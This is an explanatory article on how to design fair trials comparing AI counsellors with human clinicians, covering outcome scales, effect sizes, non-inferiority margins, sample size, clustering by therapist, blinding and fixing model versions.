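# Testing AI Counsellors Against Clinicians: Trial Design, Safety Protocols and Evidence

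## What is being compared, and what counts as proof

An AI counsellor is a conversational program that delivers psychological support or treatment. The idea dates from the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. Its successors run on phones, and health services want to know whether they treat people as well as a trained human does. Some studies of this question compare single written messages, while others compare weeks of treatment, and the "therapist" may be a graduate student or an experienced psychologist.

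### How the programs work

The oldest kind of AI counsellor follows fixed rules. Its developers write a decision tree, and the user moves through it by picking an option or typing a phrase that matches a keyword. The program then prints the reply prepared for that branch. Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, give Woebot, for depression, and Tessa, for eating disorders, as examples. A more flexible design uses machine learning to interpret free text but still picks its reply from an approved list. In both cases, developers can read every possible reply in advance. But such programs handle unexpected remarks badly, which Stade and colleagues think contributes to their high dropout rates.

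A language model, by contrast, writes its own replies. It is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Developers adapt a general model to therapy either by prompting (giving it written instructions and perhaps some examples) or by fine-tuning (training it further on chosen material). In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, for example, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) built a counsellor on OpenAI's GPT-4o to deliver one treatment technique, and tested it with artificial users and clinical experts.

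Nobody can check all the replies of such a system beforehand. Flathers, Dwyer and colleagues also point out in *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks* that suppliers update the underlying models frequently, so the result of any trial may not hold for the version in use a year later.

Many products mix scripted exercises with generated conversation, and their labels are an unreliable guide to which they use. Hua, Siddals and Ma reviewed 160 studies for *World Psychiatry* in 2025 and found products marketed as "AI-powered" that ran on simple scripts. Even researchers disagree about how to classify Woebot. Stade and colleagues class it as rule-based, while one of the reviews summarised in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) counts it as AI-driven.

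### The treatment they deliver

Most of these programs borrow from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. Its two core techniques for depression are behavioural activation, in which patients identify habits that keep their mood low and take up activities that lift it, and cognitive restructuring, in which they examine a bleak belief and correct it. Stade and colleagues give the example of someone who believes "I'm unlovable" and offers "I've always felt this way" as written evidence. A useful reply explains that evidence means facts. For anxiety, therapists add exposure, in which patients face what they fear in planned steps.

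A full course of face-to-face treatment takes months. For example, applied relaxation, a treatment for anxiety, consists of 12 to 15 weekly one-hour sessions, according to NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England.

Guided internet CBT needs far less of a therapist's time. The patient works through an online course, and someone writes feedback on the exercises. *Swedish multimodal cohort of patients with anxiety or depression* (2023) describes a programme in which patients have 12 weeks to finish ten modules. Those with depression first learn about the condition, then spend two modules on behavioural activation and two on rethinking negative thoughts. They then cover worry and sleep, and finish with a plan to prevent relapse. A psychologist comments on the homework and opens the next module once the patient has done it. The guide also follows up with patients who go quiet. In the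 Norwegian programmes described in *What I missed from my online therapist* (2023), the guide sends a text message after a week's silence and phones if necessary.

### Four different comparisons

"Comparing AI with therapists" can refer to any of four experiments.

The smallest comparison is between single written replies. A person describes a problem, a program and a therapist each answer once, and judges rate the answers without knowing who wrote which. Nobody receives treatment, and the therapist cannot use most of their usual methods, since therapists normally ask questions before they advise. Comparing a whole session is more demanding, because the counsellor has to stay coherent, decide what to pursue and respond to what the person says. Stade and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a language model could produce an alternative belief in the style of CBT, but that nobody had yet shown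 it could lead a patient to one through a series of questions.

A third kind of study compares feedback written by a program with feedback written by a person in a guided internet course. Patients get a full treatment, but much of it comes from the course modules. Schuster (2026), in *AI Agents Are Coming*, cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which patients with regular guidance did not do better by a clinically relevant amount than patients who got guidance only on request. If the amount of human feedback makes so little difference, matching a person's feedback is a fairly easy test for a program to pass.

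Only the fourth experiment, which compares a whole course of treatment by the AI counsellor with a whole course by a clinician, tests the claim most people have in mind. Schuster ranks AI systems along similar lines, from those that answer exam-style questions, through those that can manage one session or link several, to those that can plan and adjust treatment over months. He insists that technical ability at any level is separate from clinical effectiveness. A program might carry out every technique correctly and still have its patients drop out by the third week.

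### Who the human was

The human counsellors being compared vary just as much. Students are at the low end of training. In *The unified protocol as an internet-based intervention for emotional disorders* (2022), 16 graduate students did much of the guiding, under supervision, after a one-day workshop. The guides spent about 24 minutes a week on each participant. Peer counsellors draw on shared experience to support others, usually with a short training and no clinical licence. Nurses are licensed, but their training may not have covered psychotherapy.

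NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018, updated 2024) distinguishes psychological wellbeing practitioners, who deliver brief, structured help for milder problems, from high-intensity therapists, who deliver full CBT and other therapies. Under the manual, newly qualified high-intensity therapists should spend a structured first year with extra support, which suggests that the service regards them as still developing. An experienced clinician has completed that year and many more years of practice.

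Reviews often group different kinds of clinician together. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) puts counsellors, doctors and nurses into a single category, "human", so its averages cannot show which of them a program matched. To interpret any result, a reader needs to know both how experienced the clinicians were and whether they gave a full course of treatment, because a psychologist with twenty years' experience has little chance to use it in a single paragraph written to a stranger.

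### Measuring whether people got better

Most trials measure symptoms with short questionnaires that patients fill in themselves. The cut-offs and change thresholds below come from NHS England's manual. The last column gives the smallest change that is unlikely to be due to measurement error.

| Scale | Measures | Range | Clinical cut-off | Reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Depression | 0–27 | 10 | 6 |
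| GAD-7 | Generalised anxiety | 0–21 | 8 | 4 |
| SPIN | Social anxiety | 0–68 | 19 | 10 |

People completing the PHQ-9 rate how often each of nine problems has troubled them over the past two weeks, from "not at all" (0) to "nearly every day" (3). Someone who answers "more than half the days" (2) to five items and "several days" (1) to the other four scores 14, which counts as moderate depression. If they score 8 after treatment, their score has dropped by the required six points and is now below the cut-off. The choice of scale can determine a trial's result. NHS England warns that people with disabling social anxiety may score near or below the cut-offs on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, and that only the SPIN will identify them.

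A falling symptom score does not prove that the treatment worked, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst and many would have improved anyway. A randomized trial addresses this by assigning treatments by chance. The groups are then alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them can reasonably be attributed to the treatment.

Researchers express that difference as an effect size, written *d*, or *g* when they correct it for small samples:

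*d* = (mean of one group − mean of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out individual scores are. Suppose the AI group ends with an average PHQ-9 score of 9, a waiting list ends with 11.5, and the standard deviation is 5. Then *d* is the 2.5-point difference divided by 5, or 0.5. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Each estimate comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Du and colleagues pooled trials published up to July 2025 and estimated an effect on depression of 0.27 for rule-based programs, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.51. Their estimate for language models was higher, at 0.41, but the interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55. That range includes both substantial harm and a large benefit, so the result gives no grounds for ranking language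 models above the older rule-based programs.

An effect size also depends on the comparator, meaning whatever the other group received. If an AI counsellor and a therapist each beat a waiting list by 0.8 in separate trials, that does not show that they are equally effective, because the patients may have differed in severity, motivation and much else. A head-to-head trial compares the two directly by randomly assigning people to the program or to a human, usually to test whether the program is worse by more than a margin agreed beforehand.

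### Trial conditions and ordinary care

A treatment has efficacy if it works under trial conditions, with selected patients, reminders and close supervision, and effectiveness if it works in ordinary care. Treatments commonly lose some of their benefit when they move from trials to ordinary care. England's NHS Talking Therapies services still aim to match trial results, and report that about half of the people who have a course of treatment recover and two thirds show worthwhile improvement.

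Those figures need careful handling as a benchmark for AI counsellors. They have no control group, so they include people who would have recovered untreated. NHS England also counts two sessions as a "course of treatment", far fewer than NICE's 12 to 15. However, the services record outcomes for nearly everyone they treat, including people who leave early. NHS England notes that patients with missing final scores tend to have improved less, so an app that reports results only for users who stayed to the end will look better than it should when compared with these services.

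### Kabrel's criteria for comparability

Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, argues that an AI counsellor would need more than equal symptom scores to be considered comparable to human therapy, and proposes eleven criteria in four groups.

- **Use in practice:** the program keeps people engaged over time, works within real health services, and serves people who arrive for different reasons, including those in acute crisis.
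- **Outcomes:** benefits last, ideally with follow-up of at least 6 to 12 months, where most trials stop at 6 to 8 weeks. Patients also change through the relationship with the therapist, for instance by repairing a falling-out, and gain more than relief from symptoms.
- **Risk:** the program treats severe and complex illness safely, protects privacy, and has clear routes to human care and someone accountable.
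- **Research methods:** trials control for patients' expectations through blinding, recruit typical patients, and compare AI and human therapy directly.

Kabrel credits human therapy with meeting ten of the eleven criteria, all but the direct comparison. He credits AI therapy with none, but finds "limited evidence" on engagement and implementation. The scoring is generous to human therapy in places. Blinding is barely possible when a patient can see their therapist, and Kabrel concedes that human therapy does not always bring deep personal change.

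A single column for "human-delivered therapy" also hides the differences in training described above. No one would expect a student with 24 minutes a week per patient to manage severe illness. NHS Talking Therapies does not treat psychosis or bipolar disorder, and considers itself unsuitable for someone with clear plans to act on suicidal thoughts. An AI counsellor could therefore match that service for moderate depression and still fail several of Kabrel's criteria, as the service itself would. Kabrel allows developers either to prove their program across the full range of illness or to present it openly as a tool for managing symptoms in limited conditions. The criteria rule out using a trial in mild depression to support a claim about therapy in general.

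### What each kind of evidence can answer

| Evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Knowledge test or benchmark | Does the program know what a clinician should know? |
| Blind rating of single replies | Whose message do judges prefer? |
| One session | Can the program hold a therapeutic conversation, and how do people feel straight afterwards? |
| Trial against a waiting list or workbook | Does the program help more than waiting or reading? |
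| Head-to-head trial of written feedback | Can the program replace the guide in an online course? |
| Head-to-head trial of a whole course | Does the program do as well as these clinicians, for these patients? |
| Comparison with existing patient records | Are the results in the range of an ordinary service, if the patients were similar? |
| Long-term follow-up in ordinary care | Do the benefits last outside a trial? |

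Most research so far falls near the top of that list. Language models featured in 45% of the new studies that Hua and colleagues found for 2024. But of all the language-model studies in their review, only 16% tested whether patients' symptoms improved, and 77% were still early technical checks. Comparisons with human treatment are even rarer. In one of the reviews that Tieu and colleagues summarise, only one of 13 studies compared a chatbot with traditional therapy.

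## How to design a fair trial of AI counsellors against clinicians

A head-to-head trial can be unfair to either side. A mediocre program will look as good as the clinicians if the clinicians are beginners, or if so many patients drop out that neither group gets much treatment. A good program can look worse than it is if patients become discouraged when they learn that a machine writes the replies. Overrating the program is the greater danger, because careless work tends to make it easier to show statistically that two treatments are similar.

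### Superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

A superiority trial tests whether one treatment is better than another. Researchers who hope to show that two treatments are similar can use either of two other designs, defined here as in YHEC (2021), a health economics consultancy in York. An equivalence trial aims to show that the treatments differ by a clinically unimportant amount in either direction. A non-inferiority trial aims to show only that the new treatment is not worse by a clinically important amount, called the margin. A health service with a long waiting list usually needs the non-inferiority design, because it would also accept a program that turned out better than the therapist.

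A common mistake is to run a small superiority trial, find no significant difference, and conclude that the treatments are equal. Suppose 20 patients use an AI counsellor, 20 see a therapist, and both groups finish with the same average PHQ-9 score. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would still extend about 0.62 standard deviations (SD) each way, or three points if the SD is 5, so the trial couldn't rule out that the AI counsellor is three points worse.

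A non-inferiority trial reverses the burden of proof. The standard official account, FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), comes from the US drug regulator and concerns medicines, but the logic carries over. Call the benefit of the established treatment C, the benefit of the new one T, and the margin M. Researchers start from the assumption that the new treatment is unacceptably worse and try to reject it:

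- Null hypothesis: C − T ≥ M
- Alternative hypothesis: C − T < M

Researchers reject the null hypothesis if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for C − T is below the margin, M. The invented results in this table use a margin of 1.5 points on the PHQ-9.

| Human benefit minus AI benefit (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 (−1.2 to 1.2) | Non-inferior |
| 0 (−3.1 to 3.1) | Inconclusive, because the trial was too small |
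| −1.4 (−2.4 to −0.4) | Non-inferior, and also better |
| 0.9 (0.4 to 1.4) | Non-inferior, and also worse |
| 2.6 (1.7 to 3.5) | Worse by more than the margin |

A large trial can produce the result in the fourth row, even though it looks contradictory. The interval excludes zero, so the program is worse than the therapist, but by less than the researchers agreed to tolerate. The FDA warns that a successful non-inferiority trial will only rarely justify calling two drugs "equivalent" or "similar". Such a trial establishes that the new treatment works. A headline saying that an AI counsellor is "as good as a therapist" therefore usually claims more than the trial can show.

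### Choosing the margin: what patients would notice

A wide enough margin would let almost any program pass, so researchers need to justify the one they choose. One approach is to start from the smallest change that patients notice. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, interviewed 400 patients from English general practices four times, at two-week intervals. At each visit the patients filled in symptom questionnaires and said whether they felt better, worse or about the same since the last one. The researchers then looked for the drop in score beyond which a patient was more likely to report feeling better than feeling the same. For people with moderate symptoms, it was 1.7 points on the PHQ-9.

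No fixed number of points marks a meaningful improvement for every patient. Button, Kounali and colleagues (2015), in *Minimal clinically important difference on the Beck Depression Inventory*, analysed 1,039 patients from three trials and found that people who started with worse depression needed a bigger drop in score before they felt better. A percentage of the starting score fitted the data more closely than a fixed number of points. The threshold was 17.5% for most patients, but 32% for those whose depression had not responded to medication. Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, instead defined the threshold as the change at which a patient with a given starting score has a 50% chance of feeling better.

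Older thresholds have less evidence behind them. According to Kounali and colleagues, NICE's threshold of three points on the Hamilton scale, which a clinician completes after an interview, rested solely on expert opinion. The threshold also depends on who judges the improvement. A meta-analysis of antidepressant trials, *Efficacy of new-generation antidepressants assessed with the Montgomery-Asberg Depression Rating Scale*, puts it at seven Hamilton points if clinicians judge and about four if patients do.

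| Scale | Published threshold | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 1.7 points | Patients' reports, Kounali and colleagues |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 1.5 points | Patients' reports, Kounali and colleagues |
| Beck Depression Inventory | 3.5 points | Patients' reports, Kounali and colleagues |
| Beck Depression Inventory | 17.5% of starting score (32% if treatment-resistant) | Patients' reports, Button and colleagues |
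| Beck Depression Inventory | 3 points (2 if treatment-resistant) | NICE's rule of thumb |
| Hamilton | 3 points | Expert opinion at NICE |
| Hamilton | about 4 or 7 points | Patients' or clinicians' ratings |
| Montgomery-Asberg | about 5 or 8 points | Patients' or clinicians' ratings |

Some researchers prefer a single cut-off for every scale. In *What is the threshold for a clinically relevant effect?*, Cuijpers, Turner and colleagues (2014) object to a proposal to count only effects of at least 0.50 SD as clinically relevant in depression, arguing that an effect's size has little bearing on its clinical relevance.

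The PHQ-9 threshold of 1.7 points is much smaller than NHS England's six points for reliable change, but the six points allow for measurement error in one patient, and most of that error cancels out in an average over hundreds. Even 1.7 points is only a rough guide to a margin, because it describes how much one person changes over time, whereas a margin is a difference between two group averages. An average loss of 1.7 points could mean that everyone does slightly worse with the program, or that a third of patients do about five points worse and the rest are unaffected. A trial team should also report how many patients in each group improved and how many got worse.

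### Choosing the margin: how much benefit to keep

A loss too small for patients to notice can still equal a treatment's whole benefit. In the antidepressant meta-analysis, the drugs outperformed placebo by 2.07 Hamilton points (interval 1.76 to 2.37). With a margin of three points, a large enough trial would show that placebo was non-inferior to the antidepressant.

The FDA avoids this by using two margins. M1 is the full benefit that the established treatment is expected to have over a placebo, estimated from earlier trials. M2 is the largest loss of that benefit that clinicians would accept, and it cannot exceed M1. In the FDA's example, trials of the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase after a heart attack showed that it cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. To be cautious, the FDA set M1 at the lower end of the confidence interval, 2.1 points. It then decided that a new drug must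 keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The new drug, reteplase, met that standard.

Therapy researchers who use this method have to decide which benefit to use as M1. If a program replaces the whole therapist, M1 is the therapist's advantage over a credible inactive treatment. Trials against waiting lists would overestimate it. If the program only writes the feedback in an online course, M1 is what the feedback adds to the course, since both groups get the course.

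PSY-CHAI is a Swedish trial of AI-written feedback for social anxiety. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), gives a non-inferiority margin of 0.30 SD and an expected benefit of 0.46 SD for guided treatment over unguided self-help. A loss of 0.30 SD would give up about two thirds of that benefit. On the PHQ-9, with an SD of 5, the same margin is 1.5 points, just under the smallest change patients notice. The margin can therefore look strict when judged by what patients notice but lax when judged by how much of the benefit it preserves. Keeping half the benefit of feedback would require a margin of 0.23 SD.

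FDA allows a larger non-inferiority margin (M2) if the new treatment has some other important advantage, such as better safety. A developer might argue for a larger margin because an AI counsellor is available immediately and costs little. It is reasonable to put that argument to patients and clinicians before the trial starts, but the argument is weak if first made after seeing the results.

Frequent updates can make an AI counsellor progressively worse even if every version passes a non-inferiority trial. Suppose a developer tests version 1 against therapists, version 2 against version 1, and version 3 against version 2, each time with a margin of 0.30 SD. All three could pass even if version 3 is up to 0.90 SD worse than therapists. Statisticians call this "biocreep". The remedy is to keep comparing new versions with human clinicians, at least periodically.

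### How many patients, and how many therapists

The margin largely determines the size of the trial. For two equal groups,

*n* per group = 2(*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² ÷ margin²

The formula follows from how much chance can shift a result. With *n* people in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*), in SD units. The upper end of the 95% interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the observed difference, which is *z*<sub>α</sub> for a one-sided error rate of 0.025. To succeed in 80% of trials, researchers need a further 0.84 standard errors of room, which is *z*<sub>β</sub>. The margin therefore has to equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives the formula. With a margin of 0.30:

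*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.30² ≈ 175 per group

Cutting the margin from 0.30 to 0.23 SD raises the number of people needed per group to 297, and cutting it to 0.15 raises it to 698. These figures assume that the program is exactly as good as the therapist. If it is really 0.10 SD worse, only 0.20 of the 0.30 margin remains, and the trial needs 393 people per group. A team that expects to lose a fifth of its participants has to recruit 219 per group to finish with 175. Measuring each patient repeatedly gives more precise estimates, so the Swedish team can expect more than 85% power from 160 people per group, where the simple formula gives about 77%.

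The formula also treats every patient as a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong for the human group. Patients of the same therapist resemble one another in how they fare, because some therapists get better results than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strong this resemblance is. If each therapist sees *m* patients, the variance of the group's average grows by a factor of

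1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 20 patients per therapist and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. It applies only to the human group, so the 2 in the sample-size formula becomes 1 + 1.95, and the trial needs 258 people per group instead of 175. Spreading the patients over more therapists brings the number down again:

| Patients per therapist | Variance factor | Patients needed per group | Therapists needed |
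|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 192 | 39 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 214 | 22 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 258 | 13 |
| 40 | 2.95 | 345 | 9 |

If researchers ignore the clustering of patients by clinician, their confidence interval will be too narrow and they may declare non-inferiority too soon. If only a few clinicians treat all the patients, there is little reason to expect the same result from other clinicians.

The AI group has no variation between therapists if every patient uses the same program. Its results then apply only to that program, just as the results of a trial with one therapist would apply only to that therapist. But if several psychologists check the program's messages before patients see them, patients who share a reviewer may resemble one another, and the statisticians have to allow for clustering in both groups.

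### Why two groups are not enough

Suppose patients in a large, well-analysed trial do equally well with the program and with therapists. It may be that both treatments worked, or that neither did and patients improved because they had signed up at their lowest point. Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one, and a trial with only two active treatments cannot demonstrate it from its own data.

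For some drugs, past trials can make up for the lack of a placebo group. If a medicine has consistently beaten placebo, researchers can assume that it would have done so again under similar conditions. FDA calls this the constancy assumption, and says it depends on factors such as the patients, their other treatments, the outcome measures and the dose of the established drug staying similar. But it names depression and anxiety as conditions in which the assumption is unsafe, since even well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from placebo, so researchers may learn nothing from a non-inferiority trial in these conditions.

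Sloppiness in a superiority trial tends to hide a real benefit, which weakens the researchers' own case, but in a non-inferiority trial anything that blurs the difference between the groups helps the new treatment to pass. FDA's list of such faults includes loose entry criteria, poor compliance, overlapping treatments and high dropout. All of these can occur in a trial of AI counsellors. For example, patients assigned to a therapist can open a general chatbot at home, and patients assigned to the program can also see a counsellor. Recruiting people with very mild symptoms can blur the difference too. In the study by Kounali and colleagues, only 35% of mildly affected patients who said they felt better had a fall in PHQ-9 score larger than the threshold. A questionnaire that misses so much improvement is also likely to miss a difference between treatments in such patients.

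A third group can show whether the trial is able to detect an effective treatment, provided that it lacks the ingredient being tested and otherwise matches the active groups as closely as possible. In a trial of written feedback, the third group takes the same online course without the feedback. For a full course of conversation, Kabrel suggests a control chatbot that converses without using therapeutic techniques. A waiting list is a weaker choice, because its patients lack attention, structure and hope as well as therapy. If the human clinicians beat the third group, the trial had assay sensitivity, and a finding of non-inferiority can be interpreted. Otherwise, no conclusion about the program is safe, however similar the results of the two active groups.

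The third group can be fairly small because it is only needed to detect a large difference. If therapists are likely to outperform it by 0.46 SD, about 50 people are enough alongside a therapist group of the size calculated above. Because this group goes without treatment, a three-group trial is ethically limited to people who can safely wait. FDA's guidance quotes the international rule that a placebo is generally acceptable where delay would cause no serious harm, as long as patients know about the available treatments and nobody pressures them to take part.

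### Which clinicians, and how good

The trial compares the program with the clinicians, so their quality matters as much as the program's. Weak clinicians can also make the margin too wide. A team might estimate the benefit of therapy from trials with experienced psychologists, set the margin at half of that benefit, and then hire students. If the students achieve only half the usual benefit, the margin equals their entire benefit, and a useless program could pass.

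The protocol should define "experienced" before recruitment begins. A good definition combines a professional licence, training in the specific treatment and a minimum number of patients treated with it. Years since qualification are a weaker measure, because a therapist who qualified long ago may rarely treat the condition in question. The level of experience required depends on the claim being tested. A service meant to replace the written feedback of supervised trainees should be tested against supervised trainees, while a developer who wants to claim parity with experienced clinicians has to recruit them. PSY-CHAI uses both psychologists and supervised psychology students, so its average will combine their results, as reviews often do. A trial with a mixed group can still be informative if it assigns patients to clinicians at random and reports the results by level of training.

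Experience does not guarantee competence, so the trial should check clinicians' competence separately. The usual method is to record sessions and have independent experts score a random sample. For CBT, they can use the Cognitive Therapy Scale–Revised, which covers skills such as setting an agenda and guiding patients to their own conclusions. Raters should score the program's sessions on the same scale, and if they work from written transcripts, they can do so without knowing whether the counsellor was a clinician or the program. The team should set the pass mark in advance and test clinicians before they see trial patients, because removing the weaker therapists afterwards would bias the comparison against the program.

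Clinicians also need their normal working conditions, with supervision, enough time per patient and freedom to adapt the treatment. If experienced therapists have to read from a script, they can't use the judgement that experience is supposed to give them.

### Time and medium

An AI counsellor is available at any hour for as long as the patient likes, while a therapist typically offers an hour a week. If the trial keeps this difference and the program does well, researchers can't tell whether its replies were good or patients simply got more of them. Limiting the program to an hour a week would avoid this problem, but it would also remove one of the main reasons to use a program.

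Both designs are legitimate. Matching the time isolates the quality of the conversation, while letting each side work as it would in practice shows which service gives better results, which is usually what a health service wants to know. With either design, the team should log the minutes, messages and sessions each patient actually had, and the clinician's time, including any spent supervising the program.

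The medium is harder to choose, because most AI counsellors work in text and most therapists work face to face. Using text for both makes the conversations comparable and allows some blinding, but it handicaps the therapist, who cannot hear a client's voice falter or see them look away. Therapists also type far more slowly than a program, so less is said in an hour. If the program matches a therapist under these conditions, the result is evidence about therapy by text but provides little evidence about face-to-face therapy.

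Working by text handicaps clinicians least in guided internet CBT, where they already work in writing, so a comparison of feedback there is fair, though limited. For live conversation, a team can recruit clinicians who have treated patients by text before, or at least train clinicians to do so and let them practise. The most informative solution is to have the same clinicians treat one group by text and another in person. The difference between the groups' results measures how much the text format weakens treatment, and the program can also be compared with therapists working at their best. Voice programs reduce the handicap, since therapists lose less by telephone than by text, but a synthetic voice may reveal to patients whether they are talking to an AI or a clinician.

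### Separating the writer from the label

Patients usually know whether they are talking to a person or an AI, and their opinion of AI may affect both how much they improve and how they rate their own symptoms. A partial remedy is to have patients interviewed by a blind assessor, who does not know which treatment they had. The assessor asks patients not to mention their treatment, then guesses it at the end of the interview. If the guesses are right much more often than chance would predict, the blinding has failed.

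Using blind assessors does not stop patients' beliefs about who is writing from affecting the treatment itself. To separate out that effect, researchers need to vary who writes the messages independently of who patients think writes them, as PSY-CHAI does with a 2×2 design. The numbers here are invented and represent average improvements on a social anxiety scale.

| | Patient believes a human writes | Patient believes an AI writes |
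|---|---|---|
| **A human writes** | 16 | 13 |
| **An AI writes** | 15 | 12 |

An ordinary trial would compare only the 16 with the 12, and the program would appear four points worse. The full table shows that only one of those points comes from the writing and the other three come from the label. Better replies would not reduce the label's effect, but better public experience of AI might.

In this example, the label makes outcomes three points worse whether the writer is a clinician or an AI. Patients' beliefs about the writer might instead matter only when it is an AI, perhaps because suspicious patients start noticing stock phrases. Statisticians call such a pattern an interaction. Detecting one takes about four times as many people as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because an interaction is a difference between two differences.

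The design also depends on deception, which patients can accept in advance only if the consent form warns that some people will receive false information about the source. The deception works for written messages that arrive hours later, but would be hard to keep up in live conversation. If the researchers tell patients the truth after the last session, later follow-ups no longer measure the effect of belief cleanly.

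A health service will have to tell patients who is treating them, so it most needs a comparison of the two groups told the truth about who is writing. A trial with 80 people in each cell has 160 on each side when it compares human with AI writing overall, but only 80 on each side when it compares those two groups. By the simple formula, with a margin of 0.30, the smaller comparison has less than a 50% chance of success even if the two are equal. Researchers should decide at the outset which comparison their claim depends on and recruit enough people for it.

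### Missing data and interested parties

Researchers normally use intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who quit after a day. This is the cautious choice in a superiority trial, but the FDA points out that it may not be in a non-inferiority trial. Suppose therapists are 0.40 SD better than the program for people who take the treatment, and 30% of each group leave at once, with the same average outcome in both groups. The average difference across everyone is then 0.28 SD, which is inside a non-inferiority margin of 0.30 SD. Analysing only people who completed treatment avoids this dilution but loses the protection of randomization, because the people who stay with a program may differ from those who stay with a therapist. Since each analysis has a weakness, a convincing result holds up in both.

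Patients who stop treatment may still answer questionnaires, so a good team keeps measuring them. The team has to make assumptions about any scores that are still missing, and the simplest assumptions are risky. Assuming that patients with missing scores stayed exactly as they were makes the two groups look more alike, which makes non-inferiority easier to show. A stricter method is to calculate how badly the AI group's missing patients would have had to do to overturn the result. If a quarter of the AI group is missing and those patients did 0.40 SD worse than assumed, the group's average drops by 0.10 SD, a third of a 0.30 SD margin. The protocol should commit the team to reporting the point at which its conclusion would fail.

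Researchers' allegiance to one treatment is a subtler source of bias. Those who built the program may choose weak comparators and spend months refining prompts while giving therapists an afternoon's briefing. Those who train therapists may do the opposite. The best protection is to let each side prepare its own treatment and have an independent group collect and analyse the data. Registering the margin and the analysis plan before the first patient joins also helps. The PSY-CHAI record dates from April 2026, seven months after recruitment began, so it isn't enough to establish that the margin was set beforehand.

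### Patients and follow-up

A fair comparison also needs to recruit the kind of patients who seek therapy. Kabrel objects that trials often recruit through social media and mental health apps, where volunteers are already motivated and rarely in crisis. People who sign up for an AI study may also like AI more than most people do. Recruiting through clinics gives a more representative sample, and the team should report how many people refused to take part and why.

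Kabrel wants the long follow-up to cover relapse and how well people function, as well as symptoms. Researchers have to decide in advance whether patients will keep access to the program during that period. Therapy ends on a set date, but an app may stay on the patient's phone. If patients keep using it, the follow-up compares finished therapy with continuing AI support. That may be the realistic comparison, but it cannot show whether the program's benefit lasts once people stop. People in a waiting-list control group usually get treatment as soon as the main trial ends, so the follow-up also has no untreated group to show how patients would have fared anyway.

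### Keeping the program the same

Suppliers sometimes update a language model without announcing it, so a trial that recruits for nine months may end with a different program from the one it started with. The model's name is not enough to identify it. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* that "GPT-4" covers several versions that perform differently. The same version may also behave differently through a public website than through a developer's connection, because the website can add hidden instructions or tools such as web search.

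A model's settings can also affect its answers. Ko and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers gave GPT-4o four emergency cases 250 times each, at five levels of temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary. With physical examination findings included, the model's leading diagnosis was correct every time at the lowest temperature and 89.4% of the time at 1.0. The average number of different diagnoses it produced rose from 4.5 to about 26. In therapy, such variation could mean that two patients with the same problem get quite different advice.

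The safest course is to freeze the exact model version, the written instructions, the settings and any documents the program consults throughout the trial. Researchers have the most control over a model they run on their own computers. With a commercial model, they can request a fixed version and check that the supplier will keep it available until the last patient finishes. The one exception to freezing is a dangerous fault, which should be fixed even if the change complicates the experiment. The protocol should specify who may approve an emergency change, and the team should log the date and compare patients treated before and after it. Even without changes, a complete record of conversations lets others check what the program said.

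Few trials have reported these details. Ko and colleagues reviewed 74 reports of randomized trials of generative AI in medicine, 14 of them in mental health. Only 23% fully reported the model version, and 27% gave the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every reply. A report that left out any part of an item did not count. Still, a reader who does not know the version or the instructions cannot tell which program the trial tested.

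### What the reporting guidelines require

Medical journals use two main checklists for trials. SPIRIT covers the protocol, which researchers write beforehand, and CONSORT covers the report of the results. Both gained an AI extension in 2020. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) describes the 14 items that CONSORT-AI added. Researchers must state the algorithm's version, how they obtained its input data and handled poor-quality data, what skill its users need and what it produces. They must also analyse its errors, or explain why they did not, and say whether others can access it. SPIRIT-AI requires corresponding information in the protocol.

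The main checklists have since been updated. According to the *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, the 2013 version on which SPIRIT-AI was built "should no longer be used or cited". NDORMS, an Oxford University department involved in the update, reports that the new SPIRIT has 34 items and the new CONSORT has 30. The revision gives more weight to harms and to describing the treatment. A team planning a trial now has to combine the 2025 checklists with AI items written for the earlier versions.

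Those AI items also predate ChatGPT, and some suit AI counsellors poorly. CONSORT-AI requires researchers to report how they handled poor-quality inputs. That makes sense for a blurred X-ray, but it is much less clear what would count as a poor-quality message from a distressed person. None of the reports that Ko and colleagues examined met this requirement in full. CONSORT-AI also has no item for the system prompt or the temperature setting.

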